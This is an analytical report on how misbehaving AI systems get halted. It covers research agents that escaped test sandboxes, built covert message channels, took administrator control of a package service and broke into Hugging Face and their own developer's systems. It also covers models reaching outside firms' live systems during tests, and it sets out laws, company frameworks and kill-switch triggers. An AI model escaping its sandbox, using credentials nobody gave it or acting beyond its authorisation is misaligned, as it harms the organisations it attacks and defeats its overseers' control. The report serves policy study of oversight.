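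A developer that pauses a model voluntarily can decide how much to pause and when to restore it. Some weeks before the directive, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a single customer, a telecommunications company, from Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the developer complied quickly.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest record of any of the four episodes. The agents were working in sandboxes, computing environments that isolate a program from other systems. They could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and some found that they could also use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

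| 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got online through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
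| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got online again and found login credentials of Hugging Face users | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder that week and shut it out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, connected its agents to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
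| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible and its relatives |

OpenAI stopped the tests 55 days after the first sighting. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the episode in September. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until July. OpenAI similarly writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see how much the message board mattered.

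On 27 June, the responders knew that agents in a cybersecurity test were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They could have recommended ending the run, but advised that this was unnecessary. Eight days later, OpenAI staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, and within a day agents were online again. In both cases OpenAI had the power to halt the tests and knew a good deal about the trouble, but underestimated it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

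There is less evidence on whether anyone at OpenAI was relying on a colleague to act. The team that noticed the traffic in May may have assumed that security staff were dealing with it, or may have thought it trivial. Responsibility seems to have been unclear, since OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join the response when a model misbehaves and to clarify who decides whether to pause or end the activity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two independent research groups that reviewed the incident, to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore cannot establish why the warnings in May and June did not lead to a halt.

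Hugging Face acted within days of the break-in. It closed the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It recognised that an AI agent system was behind the attack but did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. It could shut the intruder out of its own systems but could not stop agents running on OpenAI's computers, where testing continued for another week.

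Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with models hosted by other AI companies, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing its agents without the cyber safeguards it uses in its products.

On 17 July OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact about the intrusion, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI made the connection three days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

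OpenAI needed time to find everything it wanted to halt. On 20 July it stopped the tests in progress and blocked new ones. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down, but they later found another version still in use and halted it on 29 July. OpenAI owned the models, employed everyone involved and did not need another company's permission. It is now building tools to find and stop tests of a given type across the company.

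OpenAI also says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the monitoring software raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided to let the test continue. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than that one. The thirty-minute rule makes it more likely that they would. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

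### The Medicare portal

The third episode involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI system accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI, the company best placed to stop the system, did not learn of the access until August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI then took between ten and forty days to tell the government. Ignorance cannot explain that second delay, though a company may reasonably want to establish what happened before reporting it. Telling a victim is different from halting a system, but a victim that is unaware of an intrusion has no reason to close its side of the connection. The Hugging Face case shows that a victim can act quickly once it knows.

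### Tests run on someone else's computers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own models' tests for similar behaviour. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment run by another company. The models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. Models from Meta and Google also reached outside companies during tests.

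In such a test, the developer can stop supplying the model's answers, and the evaluator, the outside company that runs the test environment, can cut that environment's network connection. Either would have been enough to prevent further harm. Unlike the furniture retailer and its cloud host, these two companies can each act in the other's place, so each has a reason to assume that the other is dealing with the problem. The evaluator may expect the developer to know what its model is doing, while the developer may expect the evaluator to have sealed off its own network.

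The search suggests that Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins when they happened, so the delay apparently came from ignorance. Diffusion of responsibility could have caused that ignorance, before anyone had reason to consider a halt, if the developer and evaluator each left the monitoring to the other, as Sagan feared guards might. The outcome would look the same if both had watched carefully and missed the signs.

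### Was anyone leaving it to somebody else?

None of the four episodes demonstrates diffusion of responsibility. That would require evidence that a party knew of the trouble, could have halted the system and held back because it thought another party might act. Darley and Latané could vary the number of listeners in their experiments, but nobody can repeat the events of 27 June with only one engineer on call. Messages written at the time might show what the staff expected of one another, and would be better evidence than interviews.

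The tests on outside companies' computers and OpenAI's response to the early warnings are both consistent with diffusion of responsibility, but in OpenAI's case there is stronger evidence for misjudgement. The Medicare delay was mostly due to ignorance, and Anthropic kept Fable 5 running because it thought the model was safe.

The June episode offers some evidence against a general tendency to hold back. At least six companies, including Amazon, called the government within about a day, although each might have left it to the others. But they may not have known about one another's calls, and a company has little to lose by calling. People in the volunteer's dilemma act readily when they have little to lose, and none of these companies had to switch off its own product.

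### Fourteen hundred incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database to find out how often harmful AI systems are stopped. The database is a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. His version dates from May 2026, before any of the four episodes became public, and contains 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which ruled out 187 incidents. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed before applying it to the whole set.

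| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping centre, and the centre took its robots out of service within days. The incident still counts as having no stop because the collision was already over.

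When an AI system was stopped, it was usually an institution that stopped it. Private organisations such as developers withdrew a system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

The database records only harms and near misses that somebody reported, so it cannot show how often AI systems in general are stopped in time. An engineer who quietly ends a bad run before it hurts anyone is unlikely to appear in it. Visible harms such as deepfakes are overrepresented, and half the incidents date from 2024 or later. The 80% therefore applies only to publicly reported incidents, where one would expect to find failures to stop a system in time.

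The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their differences, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. There is reason to doubt some of the agreed answers as well, since Perez rechecked 24 of them, mostly difficult cases, and changed five.

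Perez's best-known figure is that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent. Part of that total comes from his decision to class all harms from deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as legal gaps. He reasoned that victims mainly lacked a law requiring someone to act and a remedy that works across borders. He also recorded that platforms cannot reliably screen this material in advance, so another researcher could have classed many of the same cases as technical gaps. He acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this choice. If more than 190 of the 506 cases were reclassified as technical, technical gaps would be the more common kind.

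The result is reversed for the systems most like those in the four episodes, where technology was missing more often than authority. Among incidents of physical harm, authority was missing in 13 of 64 cases and technology in the other 51. Among agentic systems, which Perez defines as pursuing a goal over several steps with little human supervision, authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. Detecting a lorry in time requires different technology from finding every copy of a company's own agent, and six cases are too few to say much about hosted models.

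Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often than others, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He also warns that the two models classified a system's autonomy less reliably than they recorded what had stopped it.

Diffusion of responsibility is most likely among the 340 incidents in which someone could have stopped the system but nobody did. That category alone does not show how many parties could have acted, or whether any of them expected another to do so. It would also include an incident in which only one company could have acted and it kept a profitable product running.

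Some of the 506 legal gaps may also be relevant, because Perez counts authority as missing both when the law did not permit anyone to use an existing means of stopping a system and when it did not require anyone to. A party that is allowed but not required to act can leave the job to others. Perez's example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and that American courts used for years in bail and sentencing decisions. Researchers documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it.

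## Whom do AI laws require to stop a system?

Perez classifies the COMPAS case as one in which no law allowed or required anyone to stop the software. Legislatures can pass such a law by giving officials the power to order a halt, requiring a company to carry one out, or requiring companies to build in a way to stop their systems, but few have done so for AI.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez looked for such provisions in forty AI-governance instruments and found binding ones in seven: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content.

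He counts a provision if it empowers someone to order an interruption of a system or service, or obliges someone to carry one out or make one possible. An order to end a violation counts if obeying it might mean no longer offering the system. Cutting off a single user does not count, because everyone else keeps the service. Duties to report, assess or disclose do not count either. He also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI. One of these, a Texas law, requires a state department to suspend, revoke or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe, which is a clearer duty to halt than most of those he counts.

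The figure of seven in forty understates how often AI laws require someone to stop a system. Twelve of the forty are international agreements and principles, technical standards or company commitments, few of which could bind anyone. Another thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem and never require the operator to end a conversation. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen include a binding requirement to halt a system.

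Perez adds that only three of the seven reach a system in operation: the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese one. The others mostly suspend a service or a licence. This distinction matters more for agents whose instructions other companies are already carrying out than for a hosted model, which stops for its customers when the company stops providing the service.

### The EU's chain of duties

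The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most elaborate rules on who must stop a system. Most of these rules apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in listed fields such as hiring, education and policing, or as a safety component in products such as lifts. The furniture retailer's ordering agent fits neither category, so these rules would not require anyone to stop it from buying chairs.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up text of the Act that includes this year's changes. This text and the articles that Perez reproduces set out the following division of labour.

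| Party | What it must or may do | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Human overseer at the deployer (Article 14) | May interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, which the provider must build in | Nobody under this article |
| Deployer (Article 26(5)) | Must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk | The provider or distributor, and the national authority |
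| Distributor (Article 24) | Must correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaches the requirements, or ensure that another company does | The provider or importer, and the authorities, if there is a risk |
| Provider (Article 20) | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers; also the authority if there is a risk |
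| National market surveillance authority (Articles 79 to 83) | Must order companies to deal with a system that presents a risk, and take its own measures if they fail to correct a breach | The Commission and other member states, if the problem crosses borders or it takes its own measures |
| European Commission (Article 93) | May require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | |

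Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers. Recalling it can mean taking it out of service or disabling its use, so a recall can stop a system that customers are already running.

A deployer must suspend use of a system that poses a risk, even if the deployer has followed the instructions, but a provider must withdraw or disable a system only if the system breaches the Act. If a system meets every requirement and is still dangerous, the provider must investigate and tell the authority under Article 20. Under Article 82, the authority must then require the company concerned to remove the risk. An authority can also restrict or recall a system under Article 83 for persistent formal failings, such as missing technical documentation.

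Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the overseer be able to interrupt the system, but does not oblige the overseer to do so. The deployer must choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority. Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button or order the overseer to press it.

### A faulty recruitment system

Suppose that in 2029 two hundred employers use a recruitment system that a software firm began selling under its own name in 2028. The system relies on another developer's general-purpose model, which runs in a cloud host's data centre. After an update, the system starts rejecting applicants with career gaps, most of them mothers. A manager at a supermarket chain notices the pattern.

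The supermarket's overseer can stop the system at once. Because the system poses a risk to fundamental rights, the supermarket must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the software firm or its distributor and the national authority. If the rejections amount to a serious incident, the supermarket must tell the software firm first, then the distributor or importer and the authority. Article 26(5) does not require it to warn the other 199 employers, which can go on rejecting mothers in the meantime.

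The software firm must investigate with the supermarket. Once the firm has reason to think the system breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It has up to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authority, ten if someone has died, or two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

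The authority may also evaluate the system in response to the supermarket's warning. The Act sets no deadline for completing the evaluation. If the authority finds a breach, it gives the firm at most fifteen working days to correct it. The authority itself prohibits or recalls the system only if the firm fails to do so.

Perez criticises the Act for fixing the order in which these parties hear about a fault but not the order in which they act. The supermarket may suspend its use of the system while the firm is still investigating, or the firm may disable the system for everyone before the supermarket decides what to do. The Act does not specify whether to switch off the update, the whole system or just the rejection emails. These duties also do not require anyone to check that all two hundred employers have stopped.

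His criticism is a little too sweeping, because Article 79 does fix an order at the last stage, where the company acts before the authority steps in. This resembles the federal power in Flint, which officials could use only after judging that someone else had failed. But a European authority that has found a breach does not have to wait for the company to decide what to do. It can order a correction and set a very short deadline.

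The model's developer and the cloud host could each cut off the system for all two hundred employers, but these articles require neither to do so. Under the Act, operators are providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only rents out servers is none of these, though one that also sells the system through its marketplace may be a distributor.

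The software firm must at least have a written agreement with its suppliers. Under Article 25(4), the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply with the Act. Perez objects that the article does not cover what the companies must do for each other when they have to stop the system. But disabling a faulty system is one of the firm's obligations under the Act, so it can reasonably ask for a clause on emergency help. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which could include such a clause.

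### When another company becomes the provider

A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If the supermarket had made a recruitment tool out of a general-purpose chatbot, the supermarket would be the provider. The chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would keep its separate duties for the underlying model.

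Under the amended text, the maker would still have to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties do not include helping to stop the system, and they do not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

Perez concludes that the duty to act can move to the party less able to stop the system. But the supermarket can stop sending CVs to the chatbot, which is enough if nobody else uses its tool. His objection is stronger where a company puts its name on a system that the original firm still runs, because the company with the duty must then ask the other firm to switch off the servers. Still, the rule leaves only one of them as provider, so they cannot each wait for the other to perform the same duty.

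### Powers over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The article's heading refers to "requesting" measures, but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision for halting a general-purpose model itself.

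The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. The power would therefore probably not have applied to the internal research model that was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

This year's amendments also changed who supervises products such as a developer's own chatbot. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone now supervises that company. National authorities supervise the exceptions, which include critical infrastructure, regulated products and some systems that banks provide, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

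When a company has only one supervisor, two authorities are less likely to wait for each other to act, but the arrangement can also delay action. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's sole supervision can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. Before restricting or recalling the system, the AI Office must notify the authorities in the countries affected.

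If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order the company to comply within a set period and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The company must describe the measures it has taken, and the AI Office can inspect its systems. These rules partly address the complaint that nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped, though the reliability of the company's description depends on its own checks.

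### What applies in October 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Some commentary still gives the original start date for high-risk systems in listed fields, 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

| Provisions | Start date |
|---|---|
| Overseer's stop button, provider's corrective action, change of provider and deployer's suspension, for systems in listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
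| The same provisions, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Market surveillance authorities' powers | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's power over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms the two postponed dates. Until then, market surveillance authorities have little to enforce against high-risk systems, but they can already use their powers against practices that the Act bans.

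According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system in a listed field that was on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So a private employer could buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it for years without a legal right to a stop button.

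For now, EU officials can take AI off the market, but no duty in force under the Act requires the deployer that first sees a problem with a high-risk system to suspend it.

### Is it a mistake to give so many parties a duty?

A practical advantage of the EU's layers is that each party can stop its own part without asking permission. The supermarket, unlike the model's developer and the ministries, sees which applicants the system rejects. It can suspend its own use without cutting off the service to other employers.

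A legal duty to suspend a system also changes the incentives in the volunteer's dilemma, because a deployer that waits risks a penalty whatever the provider does. Informing the other parties is not enough, because Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to suspend its use of the system.

Perez accepts that even a single authority with all the power to stop a system would need a way to contact every company involved, and would have to arrange their actions in a workable order and then verify that each had taken effect. He argues that splitting this power among several agencies makes the task even harder.

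Some of these duties prevent delay better than others. A distributor may either withdraw a faulty system or ensure that another company does, so it has some excuse to write to the provider and wait. An importer that learns of a risk has to inform others, but Article 23 does not require it to recall systems it has already sold. Every private duty also depends on a company first deciding that its evidence is strong enough, and a deployer that relies on the provider's instructions and test results may in good faith see no reason to suspend a system.

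Separate duties work best when each party can do some good by halting alone, as the supermarket can. They work less well for an agent that runs across several companies' systems. The Act should require coordination in such cases, but it doesn't.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

The Asian laws give officials more direct powers over companies than the EU Act does, but specify less about how companies should work together. Perez reproduces the main provisions.

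| Law | What the company must do | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|
| Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Comply with a request for an emergency shutdown unless it has good cause not to | The head of any central government agency may make the request to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea: Framework Act on AI | Manage risks and respond to safety accidents | The science minister may order a company to end or correct a violation after an investigation |
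| Vietnam: Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident, and notify the authority | The responsible agencies may require suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary |
| China: generative AI rules of 2023 | Stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and report it | Regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious |
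| China: rules of 2026 on human-like AI services | Limit or stop the service on discovering a major security threat, and keep records | Regulators may order the service to stop on the same two grounds |

Korea comes closest to giving public authorities the power to stop an AI system. Under an emergency shutdown power that parliament created in 2020, any central agency can ask a developer, provider or user to shut a system down. Each agency therefore has a reason to expect another to make the request, and Perez doubts that such a scattered power could cope with a real emergency. The minister can only recommend that companies build in the means to comply. The newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to carry out a shutdown, and companies that ignore an order under that law face an administrative fine.

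Perez considers Vietnam's Article 12, in force since March 2026, the most complete allocation of responsibility in any national law he examined. Deployers and users must record and report incidents and help fix them. Officials may order a suspension without first showing that a company has failed to act, which avoids the problem in Flint. They must also verify incidents and guide how companies handle them, so they have some responsibility for following up. The article is less clear about the companies, because developers and providers have the same duty to fix, suspend or recall a system and neither is required to act first.

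In China, the provider has to act first, and regulators usually suspend a service only after giving warnings or ordering corrections. Several departments enforce the rules, each within its own field. Fines under the 2026 rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if the violation has harmed people's lives or health. Losing the service would deter a large developer far more than the fine.

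### Reports to American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most advanced models. California requires these developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, while New York requires them to report to an office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers that fail to report face civil penalties.

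Perez finds that neither law gives anyone the power to halt the model or specifies what the office that receives a report must do with it. His survey of forty instruments does not include Illinois's SB 315, which concerns audits, so it does not establish whether Illinois could order a halt.

Reporting laws reduce ignorance, which was the main problem in the Medicare case. An official who learns of an incident within a day can at least warn its victims or call an agency with wider powers. But a developer that files a report may feel it has done its part, and these laws give the official who reads the report no power to stop the model.

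California does have one law that requires companies to cut off an AI system, but only to protect the labelling of AI-made content. Under its AI Transparency Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, a company that licenses out a system for generating content must ensure that the system can mark its output as AI-made. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and the state's attorney general or a local government lawyer can ask a court to make it stop.

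## What events are supposed to trigger a halt?

A trigger is the event or evidence that is supposed to lead to a halt. In California's labelling rule, the trigger is that a licensee has disabled the marking, which is easy to check. Rules about dangerous AI seldom have such a clear trigger.

These rules use four kinds of trigger. A developer may find a worrying capability in testing, such as skill at breaking into computers. Something may go wrong in operation, as when an agent uses a password that nobody gave it. A company may break the law, or somebody may forecast harm. A system can set off only one of these. For example, the recruitment system that rejected mothers broke the law but had no alarming capability. A model that could help build a weapon has an alarming capability even if nobody ever asks it to help.

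### What developers test for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability in each field it tracks, such as cybersecurity. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could open up unprecedented new routes to such harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified them. An internal safety group advises on these decisions, but the company's leadership makes them and may reject the advice.

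In September 2026 OpenAI put a model at the Critical level, its highest threshold, for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as able to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still prepared the model for release, with stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar design. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without precautions, and adds alert thresholds intended to give warning before a model reaches them. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the precautions are good enough for release.

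Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it, and one concerns AI that automates research. Crossing a threshold does not automatically trigger a halt. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

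Anthropic's firm promises to delay a model depend on its competitors' models and safety measures. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

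OpenAI may also adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

Anthropic defends its conditions by citing a collective action problem, in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful ones paused alone. This argument is reasonable when applied to the race to build more capable models, where one company's pause doesn't stop the others. But it is a weaker reason to leave a particular model running while it is harming people, since withdrawing the model ends at least that harm. The conditions also mean that a developer must look at what its competitors are doing before it knows whether its own policy requires it to stop.

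The thresholds mostly govern building and releasing models, and are much less specific about what to do when a model that customers already use starts to misbehave. This gap has been known since at least 2023, when *Deployment corrections* explored contingency plans for dangerous models that get past pre-release checks.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met without a dangerous model. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider it met if it comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding test, since if a normal year multiplied the combined effect of computing power and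 better algorithms by nine, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by about 81.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR, an independent research group, examined the confidential version of that report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. The difference between 1.97 and 2 can hardly matter to anyone's safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

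On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

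A forecast can give earlier warning than test scores, which reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Anthropic removed its predictions for future models from what METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

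Under the policy, meeting this threshold calls for ambitious security research, thorough logging of AI development and tests of the models' behaviour, but does not by itself stop a training run or withdraw a model. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Alerts, injuries and unacceptable risks

In November, OpenAI adopted a much more direct trigger for its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that gives every research job an identity number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. If monitoring software signals that a job should stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests. The model's output ends at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to the models.

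For training, OpenAI has also fixed one trigger in advance. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. In May and June, OpenAI staff saw agents getting past network restrictions and had to decide how much it mattered. An automatic stop would have removed that decision if it had covered those tests and the monitor had worked. Control Room does not cover models that customers use. OpenAI has other systems for taking those models down when required, but this does not specify which events would require it.

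Statutes cover events in operation more fully, but mostly to require that they be reported. California's SB 53 defines four critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act closely follows these categories.

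OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for its legal duties, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* puts the newer document's threshold for systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, sets a far higher threshold for disaster. OpenAI's incident plan at least lets automated monitoring, employees and users all flag a possible incident.

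Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.2 of the Code goes beyond reporting by allowing a developer to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks of a model, including one already on sale, are not acceptable or foreseeably soon will not be, the developer must take measures that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. However, the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its own models meet them.

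An EU deployer's duty to suspend a high-risk system can also apply before any harm occurs. The deployer must suspend use once it has "reason to consider" that using the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Korea's imminent-harm test is narrower and would not cover a slow or purely financial disaster.

### Borrowed passwords at three customers

Suppose it is January 2028, and the EU's postponed duties for AI systems in listed fields now apply. A developer sells a model through a cloud company's marketplace. On Monday, a freight company's agent running on the model signs in to a customs broker's computer with a password that nobody gave it. By Tuesday evening, agents running on the same model at an accountancy firm and a recruitment agency have obtained other outside firms' credentials. Nobody has found any missing money or damaged data. The customers operate in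 every jurisdiction discussed below, and the recruitment agency bought its system that month.

| Rule | Is the trigger met? | Who judges | By when must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, if Anthropic is the developer | Probably not; the incidents are evidence about sabotage risk, but not a threshold in themselves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No deadline for a halt |
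| OpenAI's framework, if OpenAI is the developer | Only if the incidents reveal a higher capability than OpenAI had found | Company leadership, with advice from the safety group | No deadline for a halt |
| Google DeepMind's framework, if it is the developer | Only if the incidents reveal such a capability | The company's governance bodies | No deadline for a halt |
| EU Code, Measure 4.2 | Perhaps, if the developer no longer finds the risk acceptable | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | No fixed number of days |
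| California's SB 53 | Probably not: nobody is hurt, and nothing suggests that the model deceived its developer | The developer | If met, a report within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | The developer | If met, a report within 72 hours |
| EU deployer's duty | Perhaps for the recruitment agency, if applicants' data is at risk; not for the others, whose systems are not high-risk | The agency | If met, it must suspend use and inform others without undue delay |
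| Korea's emergency shutdown | No, unless life or body is in imminent danger | The head of a central government agency | Only after an agency makes a request |
| Cloud host's contract | Probably, if it allows suspension for a security threat | The host | Never; the contract permits a halt but does not require one |

The recruitment agency is the only party that may be legally required to stop anything immediately, and it can stop only its own agent. If the same thing happened in one of OpenAI's research jobs and the monitor caught it, the job would lose access to its model within 35 seconds of the decision to stop.

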